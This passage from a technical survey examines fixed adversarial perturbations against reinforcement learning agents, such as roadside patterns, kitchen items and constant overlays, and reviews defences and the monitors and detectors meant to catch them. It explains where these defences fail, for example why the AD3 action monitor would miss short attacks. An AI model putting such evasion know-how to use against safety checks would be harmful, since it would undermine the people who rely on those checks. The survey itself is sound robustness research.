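Fixed perturbations have a clearer advantage in experiments. An experimenter can switch off a per-frame attack and see whether the agent recovers, but finer tests are difficult. If the experimenter leaves out the perturbation at step 12, the agent acts differently and sees different views from then on. If the attacker is still computing perturbations, the later ones will also change, and recorded perturbations will no longer fit what the agent sees.

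An experimenter can cover the left half of a roadside sign, replace the sign with a grey board, or move the sign a metre back, as Buddareddygari and colleagues did with their pattern. Nothing else in the starting scene has to change.

Such tests can correct a mistaken explanation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pong agent that learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which the computer always moves towards that height. Hiding the opponent or changing how it moves makes the agent play worse. *Importance maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, do not reveal this reliance. They highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent watches everything a good player would.

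Blüml and colleagues argue that only a change to the environment can expose this kind of shortcut. They built more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, and most of the variations shouldn't make the game harder for a person. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball flies towards the agent. In a version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars have stopped. If an agent does worse on an easier game, the change isn't obstructing it, so these tests avoid the problem with the drone's sharp turns.

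All the kinds of agent the researchers tested lost a significant part of their score on a set of about 30 game variations. In a study of 128 people, players generally coped with the changes. Each person practiced one game for up to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. The researchers chose variations for this study on which most agents had done badly, so the comparison shows that agents can fail on changes people handle, but not how common such failures are.

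*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) gives a more formal account of this approach. It describes two agents that both collect a reward almost every time in ordinary tests, so an analyst might conclude that both have learned the general task. Changing the environment in a controlled way can reveal whether they have.

But finding the cause of a failure doesn't explain how it produces the failure. Taking three items off the counters gets an Overcooked agent working again, and hiding the contorted blocker lets the runner in You Shall Not Pass reach the finish line. The cause is certain in both cases, but nobody can explain why an onion on a counter stops an agent from cooking.

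The closed loop makes this harder, because an onion might cause one wrong move at step 5 that puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it would fail even if the onion vanished. An experimenter could check this in a simulator by deleting the onion at different steps in separate runs to find when removing it stops helping. If it stops helping early, the onion's continued presence doesn't explain the rest of the failure.

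### What has the policy learned to rely on?

People can nearly always come up with an explanation for an adversarial pattern. Casper and colleagues therefore ask whether their patches work because of the features people see in them or because of patterns that people overlook. They test an explanation by using it to make a prediction about natural images. If the coloured circles in a patch make the classifier mistake a bee for a fly, then a photograph of a traffic light should do the same. When they pasted a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the classifier went from 55% confident that the picture showed a bee to 97% confident that it showed a fly.

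This is good evidence because the traffic light contains none of the attacker's pixels. However, for most of their attacks, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural images as patches and present the six of 50 pictures on which the chosen patch worked best. The test shows that some of their explanations are right, but not what share are.

The same test would work for Lee and colleagues' patterned bottle, which draws a robot's gripper away from a can of soup. A researcher would guess from the texture which feature attracts the gripper, then find an ordinary object with that feature and another without it. If the gripper goes only to the first object, the researcher has learned something about the policy from the texture.

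Researchers can also look inside the network without changing the scene. The CoinRun researchers used *attribution*, which divides a network's output among the things that contributed to it. They applied it to the network's estimate of its chance of finishing the level. Coins usually raised the estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies lowered it.

They checked this by editing the network's weights to remove the signal they had identified with buzzsaws. The network lost 0.37% of levels to buzzsaws before the edit and 12.76% afterwards, while other kinds of failure hardly changed, so it did use that signal to avoid buzzsaws. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited network lost 32.2% of levels to them. This was far more than the edited network had lost, so the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws, which the attribution had missed. Making buzzsaws invisible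 is itself a fixed change to the environment, and it showed that the internal explanation was incomplete.

Attribution can also fail to separate cues that always appear together. In CoinRun the coin is always at the end of the level, so a network that relies on the coin and one that heads for the end behave alike. *HackAtari* (2024) cites CoinRun agents that learned the wrong goal even though the game generates a new layout for every level. Moving the coin shows which of the two a network has learned.

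The CoinRun work also suggests that interpretability depends on the victim's training as well as on the attack. Two researchers rated the features that attribution found, and judged between 4% and 53% of them interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, compared with 70% to 96% in networks trained on 100,000 levels. The ratings were subjective, and the researchers call their hypothesis about training diversity "highly unproven". If it is right, a fixed perturbation might be interpretable only when the agent has had varied training, rather than memorising a few scenes.

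### A quirk of one policy or a property of the task?

If a perturbation does reveal something general, it may apply only to this network or to every network trained on the same task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) tested how well a perturbation computed for one frame works on others. Korkmaz took one frame from an Atari game, computed a small change that would alter the agent's action in that frame, and added the same change to every frame of a different episode. In another test, the frame came from a different game than the episode.

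The table shows the percentage of the possible damage that each perturbation did. A value of 0% means the agent got its normal score, and 100% means it got the score it would get by always choosing the worst action. All the perturbations are the same size.

| Game | New change for each frame | One change, same game | One change, another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 64.6 | 76.4 | 49.6 | 7.8 |
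| RoadRunner | 82.1 | 96.1 | 81.6 | 2.7 |
| JamesBond | 9.8 | 61.2 | 91.0 | 3.8 |
| CrazyClimber | 75.0 | 98.0 | 99.3 | 5.4 |
| TimePilot | 81.5 | 51.7 | 31.2 | 3.1 |
| Pong | 99.5 | 100.0 | 94.6 | 4.5 |

In five of the six games, the single change did more harm than making a new change for every frame. In JamesBond, this happened because the per-frame changes pushed the agent towards a different wrong action each time, while the single change kept pushing it towards action 12. Repeating that action stops the player from jumping far enough to clear the obstacles. This is the best Atari example of one lasting cause explaining an episode, although the pattern means nothing to a person. The effect is weaker in other games. One action accounted for 71% of the altered decisions in CrazyClimber but only 19% in TimePilot.

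Korkmaz concludes that these sensitivities are properties of the training environments, not of individual policies. The results within single games fit that conclusion, because a change computed on an ordinary policy also harmed policies trained to resist attacks in the same game. It did 40% of the possible damage in RoadRunner, 76% in BankHeist and 100% in Pong.

The more widely a perturbation works, the less it helps explain what any one policy has learned to do. A pattern that works in both RoadRunner and CrazyClimber can't depend on anything about roads or climbing. It probably exploits the games' shared screen format, or the agents' shared training method or similar networks.

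Whether a change from one game also works in another depends on how the attacker computes it, too. The results in the table come from a method that favours changes to few pixels. With a more common method, a change from another game did no more harm than random noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot.

Changes that are easy to describe can do as much damage as optimised ones. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, made simple changes to every frame of five Atari games, such as blurring, rotating or shifting the picture, without using any information about the policy. In BankHeist, rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees did 99.7% of the possible damage, compared with 98.2% for an attack optimised for each frame. In Pong, shifting the picture two pixels along one axis and one along the other made the agent lose every point.

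These perturbations are easy to describe, and the same cause is present throughout the episode. They show that the agents, which trained only on perfectly aligned images, depend on that alignment. This finding isn't very specific, and anyone could have guessed it from the training data without an attack.

Some of the changes were obvious. For the game Riverraid, Korkmaz multiplied each pixel's brightness by 2.4 and subtracted 275, which turns everything darker than about 115 black on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Policies trained to resist attacks were also more vulnerable than ordinary ones to several of the changes, so the sensitivity can't come from the game alone.

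Researchers could settle the question for a given perturbation by testing it on several policies trained on the same task from different random starting points. If only one policy fails, the perturbation exploits a quirk of that network. Existing results suggest a mixture of such quirks and weaknesses that agents share, since Wang and Liu's kitchen items lost only part of their advantage over random ones against agents they weren't designed for.

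### What people can predict

This leaves open whether people understand fixed perturbations any better than per-frame noise. Some studies of image classifiers have measured people's understanding directly, and their results suggest that such noise can be more meaningful than it looks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) reports that people could predict how a machine would label images designed to fool it, including some that look like television static. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), people looked at perturbations alone and could often tell what the original images had shown. However, recognising an object in the noise isn't the same as predicting an agent's behaviour.

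*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest measurement to what is needed. The researchers trained a classifier to respond to 12 hidden triggers, such as a smiley face, a fork or a wood-grain texture. They then used nine methods to try to reconstruct the triggers by generating or selecting images that provoked the same response. They showed these images to 1,000 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

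No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average. The best methods included one that selects natural images and generated patches of the kind that Casper and Nadeau's team had introduced. No method worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, like the wood grain. The task was also easier than real debugging, because deliberate training creates unusually strong triggers and the people had a list of answers to choose from, which an engineer examining a strange pattern on a billboard would not have.

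Studies have asked people to predict the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents, but to test explanations rather than attacks. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people guessed an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. The new method's explanations multiplied the odds of a correct guess by 4 to 18, depending on the comparison. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) is closer to the problem of a fixed perturbation. Its participants had to identify which traffic event made a simulated driver switch policies, then try to refute their own answer. In *Beyond Value* (2022), AI researchers who used a structured set of tests found previously unknown flaws in a strategy-game agent.

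### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would have to separate two things that usually go together. Fixed perturbations are often made of objects with names, and per-frame ones are usually made of pixels, so a simple comparison would mix up the effect of staying fixed with the effect of having a name. Four kinds of attack on the same driving policy would separate them:

| | Made of pixels | Made of things with names |
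|---|---|---|
| Changes at every step | New noise in the camera feed | Traffic rearranged at every step |
| Stays fixed | A printed pattern by the road | A cone or parked car in an unusual place |

The researchers would adjust the attacks until they all reduced the agent's return by the same percentage, since pixel budgets and numbers of cones aren't comparable. They would also have to amplify faint noise on the participants' screens, or people might do badly just because they couldn't see it.

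Each participant would watch several failed drives with the perturbation marked, then see the start of new drives and predict whether the car will fail and which way it will turn. Some of the new drives would change the scene, for example by turning the sign away from the road or moving the cone ten metres further on, so that participants couldn't succeed through simple extrapolation. If an attack changes at every step, the researchers would rerun it in the new scene. Half of the new drives should end in failure, so that people who always predict failure score no better than chance.

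Two further tasks would cover the other meanings of "interpretable". To test description, a participant would describe the perturbation in one sentence, and somebody else would try to pick it out of eight using only that sentence. To test whether people know what the policy relies on, participants would choose an ordinary object that they expect to cause the same failure, and the researchers would put it in the scene. Knowledge of the cause could also be tested as in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), where 70 participants had to identify which features of an agent's surroundings had led it to do something unexpected.

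All the attacks need the same goal, because an attacker who always steers the car left is easy to predict whether or not anyone understands the perturbation. CopyCAT's victim, for example, is predictable to anyone who knows the policy that the attacker is imitating. The number of possible answers must also match. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) compares a task with four possible actions, where a guess would be right 25% of the time, with one that has 144, where it would be right less than 1% of the time.

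Detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% correct would take about 390 independent predictions for each kind of attack. Predictions about the same sign aren't independent, so the researchers would need dozens of different signs, cones and noise attacks, as well as many people.

If people predict the effects of a printed pattern better than those of changing noise, keeping a perturbation fixed makes it easier to interpret. If they do equally badly with both but well with cones and rearranged traffic, interpretability depends on whether the perturbation has a name. Evidence from image classifiers makes the second result more likely when people are asked to describe a perturbation. A fixed pattern is more likely to help them predict what the agent will do, since it may keep pushing the agent the same way, as the single change did in JamesBond.

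## What protects an agent against fixed perturbations?

The best-supported protection is to train the agent in varied environments that include the kind of change it will later meet. Some defences built for small per-frame changes also work against constant overlays, but only if the overlay changes the pixels by a limited amount, and they help little when somebody rearranges the objects in a scene. Removing the perturbation is often not enough. In a 2026 test, a simulated robot arm finished its task in only 36% of episodes when an adversarial patch disappeared after misleading it for about two seconds.

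### Making the policy less sensitive

Zhang and colleagues proved that an attack can't cost an agent much return if no permitted falsehood changes its action probabilities much. *State-adversarial regularisation* turns this into a training goal by adding a penalty to the usual loss. For a DQN agent, the penalty is

$$\mathcal R(\theta)=\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\,\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q_\theta(\tilde s,a)-Q_\theta(\tilde s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}$$

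Here $a^*$ is the action the network rates highest in the true state $s$, and $B(s)$ contains every false state the attacker may show. The bracket is positive if the network rates another action above $a^*$ in some false state. Training lowers the penalty until the network rates $a^*$ at least $c$ higher than any other action in every false state.

A per-frame attack with a budget of 1/255, or one brightness level, lowered an ordinary Pong agent's score from 21 to −21, while a regularised agent still scored 21. In RoadRunner, a regularised agent still scored about 20,400 under attack, down from 34,000. Mixing attacked frames into the training data did not protect a Pong agent, which scored 10 without an attack and −21 with one.

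*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL, which has a similar aim. For each action, RADIAL computes the lowest and highest values the network could output for any permitted input. If the range for a worse action overlaps the range for the chosen one, an attacker might be able to make the agent choose the worse action, so the training loss penalises the overlap. The penalty is larger when the other action is much worse.

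A third method leaves the trained network alone and changes how it picks an action. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, choose the action with the best worst case:

$$a=\arg\max_{a}\ \min_{s\in B(s_{\text{adv}})}Q(s,a)$$

where $s_{\text{adv}}$ is what the agent observes. The method replaces the exact minimum, which takes too long to compute, with a guaranteed lower bound. A robot that sees a pedestrian two metres away then acts as if the pedestrian could be anywhere within the permitted error of that spot.

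All three methods need a limit on how much the observation can differ from the true one. They can therefore protect against a faint constant overlay, but a printed sign is likely to exceed the limit. They don't apply to a misplaced cone, because the agent observes it correctly.

### Predicting the next frame

*Visual foresight* detects attacks by comparing the agent's response to the observed frame with its response to a predicted one. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a network on a million frames per game to predict the current frame from earlier frames and the agent's actions. The policy processes the observed frame and the predicted one. If it would act very differently on the two, the program flags an attack and uses the action for the predicted frame.

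The earlier frames may contain perturbations too. Lin and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the attacker designed those perturbations to fool the policy, not the predictor.

Tekgul and Marchal tested two defences, foresight and state-adversarial regularisation, against UAP-S, UAP-O and OSFW(U), their constant patterns for Atari games. The table gives average returns over ten games. Under attack, undefended agents averaged about −20 or less in Pong and 4 or less in Freeway.

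| Game and budget | Defence | No attack | FGSM, every frame | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 0.01 | Foresight | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −21.0 |
| Pong, 0.01 | Regularisation | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, 0.02 | Foresight | 21.0 | 21.0 | 9.4 | 5.3 | −20.5 |
| Pong, 0.02 | Regularisation | 21.0 | −14.6 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| Freeway, 0.01 | Foresight | 32.0 | 32.6 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 20.9 |
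| Freeway, 0.01 | Regularisation | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Freeway, 0.02 | Foresight | 32.0 | 32.6 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 4.4 |
| Freeway, 0.02 | Regularisation | 30.0 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 30.0 |

Foresight fully restored the Pong score against per-frame FGSM but not against any of the constant patterns. This is probably because the predictor copies a pattern present in every recent frame into the predicted frame, as if it were part of the scene, so the policy makes the same mistake on the real and predicted frames. The predictor can't copy a pattern forward in this way if it changes at every frame. Inspecting the predicted frames would show whether this happened.

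Regularisation, by contrast, failed because the perturbations were too large, not because they were fixed. In Pong, it held completely at 0.01 and collapsed at 0.02, against FGSM as well as the constant patterns. The agents had trained with a budget of about 0.004, and Tekgul and Marchal report that training with larger budgets led to poor performance. In Freeway, the defence held at 0.02, but the return fell to about 21 at 0.05. The defence also lowered the agent's return from 34 to 30 when there was no attack.

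### Watching the agent's actions

Tekgul and Marchal's own defence, AD3, checks for unusual sequences of actions and does not use the images. It first records 12 clean episodes and estimates how likely each action is to follow each other action. It then measures how much these probabilities normally vary over another 24 clean episodes and uses this to set a threshold. During a game, AD3 keeps comparing the current probabilities with the learned ones and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds the threshold by a set margin within a window of 200 steps.

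AD3 detected every attack in Pong without a false alarm. In Freeway, it did so for 12 of 15 combinations of agent and attack. It worked less well in Breakout, where attacked games often ended before AD3 had processed enough actions.

An agent that detects an attack still needs a way to respond to it. In one comparison at a budget of 0.02, regularised agents lost at least 90% of their Pong games, while agents with AD3 lost none, because the researchers didn't count a game as lost once AD3 had raised an alarm. Stopping is a reasonable response in Pong, but a car on a motorway can't simply stop.

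AD3 also assumes that the attack affects behaviour for most of the episode. In most of the tests it skipped the first 400 steps, when its estimates are still unstable. The attack with Buddareddygari and colleagues' roadside pattern took only 25 steps, so AD3 would almost certainly miss it. AD3 would have a better chance of detecting an attack in which items on the counters bring an Overcooked agent to a standstill, but the agent would already have failed by then.

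### When the test suits the defence

Most of these defences limit how much each pixel can change, and their developers test them with attacks that stay within the same limit. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* argues that such attacks make defences look better than they are, because they rarely change what an image shows. In a driving simulator, noise of up to 15 brightness levels per pixel made the picture visibly grainy, but the pedestrians were still at the crossing. A defence that removes noise can therefore recover the scene.

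The paper's own attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model trained on normal play to generate a plausible but false next frame, and steers the model towards frames that would make the agent choose a bad action. One version, SHIFT-O, might erase a pedestrian from an otherwise accurate view. The other, SHIFT-I, shows the agent a continuous but imaginary drive in which it has already passed the crossing.

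The strongest defences in the study also use diffusion models, to work out the true state from a suspicious image. In Freeway, an agent with one of these defences scored 30.0 points under a standard attack with a budget of one brightness level and 29.0 with a budget of fifteen. SHIFT-O reduced the score to 21.8 and SHIFT-I to 10.6, so someone who ran only the standard attack would wrongly conclude that the agent was nearly immune. Agents with state-adversarial regularisation, which can withstand small perturbations in Pong, lost every point there under SHIFT.

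The argument applies even more strongly to fixed perturbations made of real objects than to SHIFT, which is not a fixed attack. An onion on a counter looks normal, and a denoising defence should leave it in the image because it is really there.

Pixel limits are also a poor guide to how noticeable simple changes are, such as a tilted camera. In all five Atari games that Korkmaz tested, a rotated picture was closer to the original than an optimised attack was, according to a measure that approximates human judgement. But a rotation changes pixels along every edge, so it can easily exceed a small per-pixel limit. Training a defence within such a limit leaves out these rotations, which may be why adversarially trained agents did worse than ordinary ones on several of these simple changes.

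### Training in disturbed kitchens

Wang and Liu designed a defence for the rearranged kitchens of their Overcooked attack. The obvious approach is to let the agent practise in those kitchens. But reinforcement learning needs some reward to learn from, and an agent that three stray items have disabled may never serve a soup. Their method, *Boosted Adversarial Training* or BAT, therefore gets the agent working again before it practises:

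1. The program attacks the trained agent and keeps the five most promising arrangements of items. It adds five random ones.
2. It records 20 games in the normal kitchen.
3. It trains a copy of the agent on these recordings by supervised learning. For the original frames, the copy should act as the old policy did. For the same frames with the extra items drawn in, it should act roughly as if the items weren't there.
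4. The copy then practises by reinforcement learning for 8 million steps, in the normal kitchen and the ten altered ones.

The word "roughly" in the third step matters, because an agent that copied its old actions exactly would learn to ignore the kitchen. Wang and Liu soften the target by dividing the network's raw action scores $z_a$ by a temperature $T$ of 1.5:

$$\pi^{T}(a)=\frac{e^{z_a/T}}{\sum_{a'}e^{z_{a'}/T}}$$

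If the old policy chose between two actions with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the softened target would be about 81% and 19%. This leaves the agent some freedom to discover that an extra onion is useful.

The table compares BAT with three alternatives, using scores averaged over all six kitchen layouts for agents trained by self-play. Extra training gives the agent as much additional practice as BAT does, but only in the normal kitchen. Varied starts uses the same set of starting kitchens as BAT but skips the supervised step. RADIAL represents defences against small input changes.

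| Training | No added items | Random items | Designed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

RADIAL lowered the agent's normal score by a third and added little protection. The lack of protection isn't surprising, because RADIAL guarded only against changes of up to 1/255 in each number of the agent's map. An added onion probably changes a number from 0 to 1, which is 255 times as much.

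BAT agents also scored higher than the others in a normal kitchen. When BAT started from agents that had trained with varied partners, the averages rose further, to 454, 293 and 194. Designed items still cut BAT agents' scores by more than half.

### Does variety do most of the work?

Varied starts alone achieved about three quarters of BAT's improvement over extra training, with both random and designed items. Under attack, BAT did far better than varied starts in two layouts, Cross (196 against 91) and Clear Div. (248 against 114). Across the other four layouts, varied starts did slightly better on average (142 against 135). BAT's supervised step seems to help a lot in some layouts and hardly at all in others.

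The comparison can't show whether the variety has to be adversarial, because half of the altered kitchens in the varied starts also came from the attack. Training another group on only random arrangements would settle this. If that group did as well, developers could skip the attack and scatter a few items around during training.

Variety in training helps only if it includes the kind of change the agent will face. The robot policy that Liu and colleagues trained with PPO on varied table surfaces coped better with new tables than with textures laid over the objects and the arm. Developers should therefore vary the objects during training if they expect stray objects, and the grip if they expect icy roads. It is harder to prepare an agent this way for a pattern that an attacker optimises after training.

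### Could an agent learn to discount a constant change?

A perturbation that never varies gives an agent time to work out what is wrong. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* points out that once the adversary's rule is fixed, the agent faces a *partially observable* problem, in which a single observation doesn't reveal the true state. The best policy then usually depends on the history of observations and actions. In a small grid world, an adversary that misreported the agent's position by one cell repeatedly drove a memoryless agent into a trap. A planning program used the history to find a more robust policy, though it was told how the adversary behaved.

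The paper also reports experiments on four simulated control tasks in which agents and adversaries were trained in turn. Agents with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, were more robust than agents without one. But these adversaries could apply a different perturbation in every state, so the result isn't specific to constant perturbations.

Memory can also fail to help, as the agent on a line shows. The agent reads $r_t=x_t+b$, where $x_t$ is its position and $b$ is a constant bias, and then moves by $-k\,r_t$. Its next reading is

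$$r_{t+1}=x_t-k\,r_t+b=(1-k)\,r_t$$

The bias cancels out, so the agent gets exactly the readings that an unbiased agent would get from a different starting point. Even with a perfect memory of its readings and movements, it can't detect the bias without another source of information, such as its rewards or a landmark whose position it knows. Altered physics is easier to notice. If the surface multiplies each movement by $g$, the next reading is $(1-gk)\,r_t$, and two readings are enough to work out $g$.

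If an agent's training had included many different overlays, it might learn to subtract a constant overlay from its camera image. Most of the image shifts as the agent moves, so averaging many frames would reveal the overlay, along with a scoreboard or anything else that stays in one place. Averaging would not reveal a printed adversarial sign, because it moves through the image just as a harmless sign would. The agent could notice only that its actions were turning out badly, possibly after it had already left the road.

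### Is removing the perturbation enough?

In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm remains after an adversarial patch disappears. They attacked the imitation-trained policy OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's Long and Goal suites. With the patch present throughout, the success rate fell from 91% to 9% on Long and from 94% to 20% on Goal.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the episodes but removed the patch partway through and let the same policy carry on. The policy plans its movements in chunks of eight steps, and each chunk takes 0.4 seconds. They removed the patch up to five chunks after it had clearly begun to change the robot's actions.

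A robot might fail after an adversarial patch simply because it had made large errors for two seconds. So the researchers ran the same episodes with three other disturbances that all stopped at the same moment. The first was a patch of random pixels. The second added errors to the robot's actions that were as large as those caused by the adversarial patch, but in random directions. The third added errors of that size in a direction that stayed the same throughout the episode. The table shows how often the robot then finished its task on LIBERO-Long.

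| Chunks after onset | Adversarial patch | Random patch | Errors in random directions | Errors in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% |

After five chunks, only 36.2% of the attacked episodes were recoverable, compared with 89.9% and 87.0% for errors of the same size. The results on Goal were similar, at 39.3%, 93.3% and 85.4%. The patch must therefore cause errors that are especially bad for the task, since neither their size nor a steady push in some direction explains the damage. The study doesn't identify what makes these errors so bad.

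"Recoverable" here means that the robot could finish before its time ran out. No object left the workspace, and every failed episode ended because the robot ran out of steps. Some of these robots might have succeeded with more time, and running longer episodes would distinguish those that were only delayed from those that were stuck.

Wu and colleagues also built a *recovery adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes how the policy behaves while the patch is still visible. They collected states that the attack had led to, and kept those in which the original policy would succeed if the patch vanished but fail if it stayed. The adapter learned to choose, from the patched view, the action that the original policy $\pi_0$ would choose from the clean one:

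$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\big\|\pi_\theta(R(s)\oplus\delta)-\pi_0(R(s))\big\|_1$$

In this formula, $R(s)$ is the camera view of state $s$ and $R(s)\oplus\delta$ is the same view with the patch. Training also included ordinary examples so the policy would keep its normal skills. The next table gives success rates with patches the adapter was not trained on, grouped by how long after the onset the adapter was switched on.

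| Defence | Long, after 1 chunk | Long, after 5 chunks | Goal, after 1 chunk | Goal, after 5 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Training with altered brightness and colour | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Training with patches on ordinary views | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| Recovery adapter | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

Waiting four more chunks, or 1.6 seconds, cut the adapter's success rate by more than half on both suites. The adapter did no better than ordinary training with patches pasted onto normal views, so collecting states from real attacks seems to have added little. Altering the brightness and colour of the training images didn't help at all, which is another case where the training data varied in the wrong way.

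A defence that is activated only after an alarm would need a very fast detector. Five chunks are 40 steps, and AD3 usually needs 400 steps just for its estimates to settle. But the adapter hardly affected success when there was no patch, so a developer could leave it on from the start and do without a detector. Wu and colleagues tested only delayed activation, so it is unclear how well this would work.

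The patch in this study was fixed in the image, not in the scene, so it covered the same region of both camera views no matter how the arm moved. A printed patch on the table could drop out of view without anyone intervening, but the robot would still have to continue from whatever position it had reached because of the patch.
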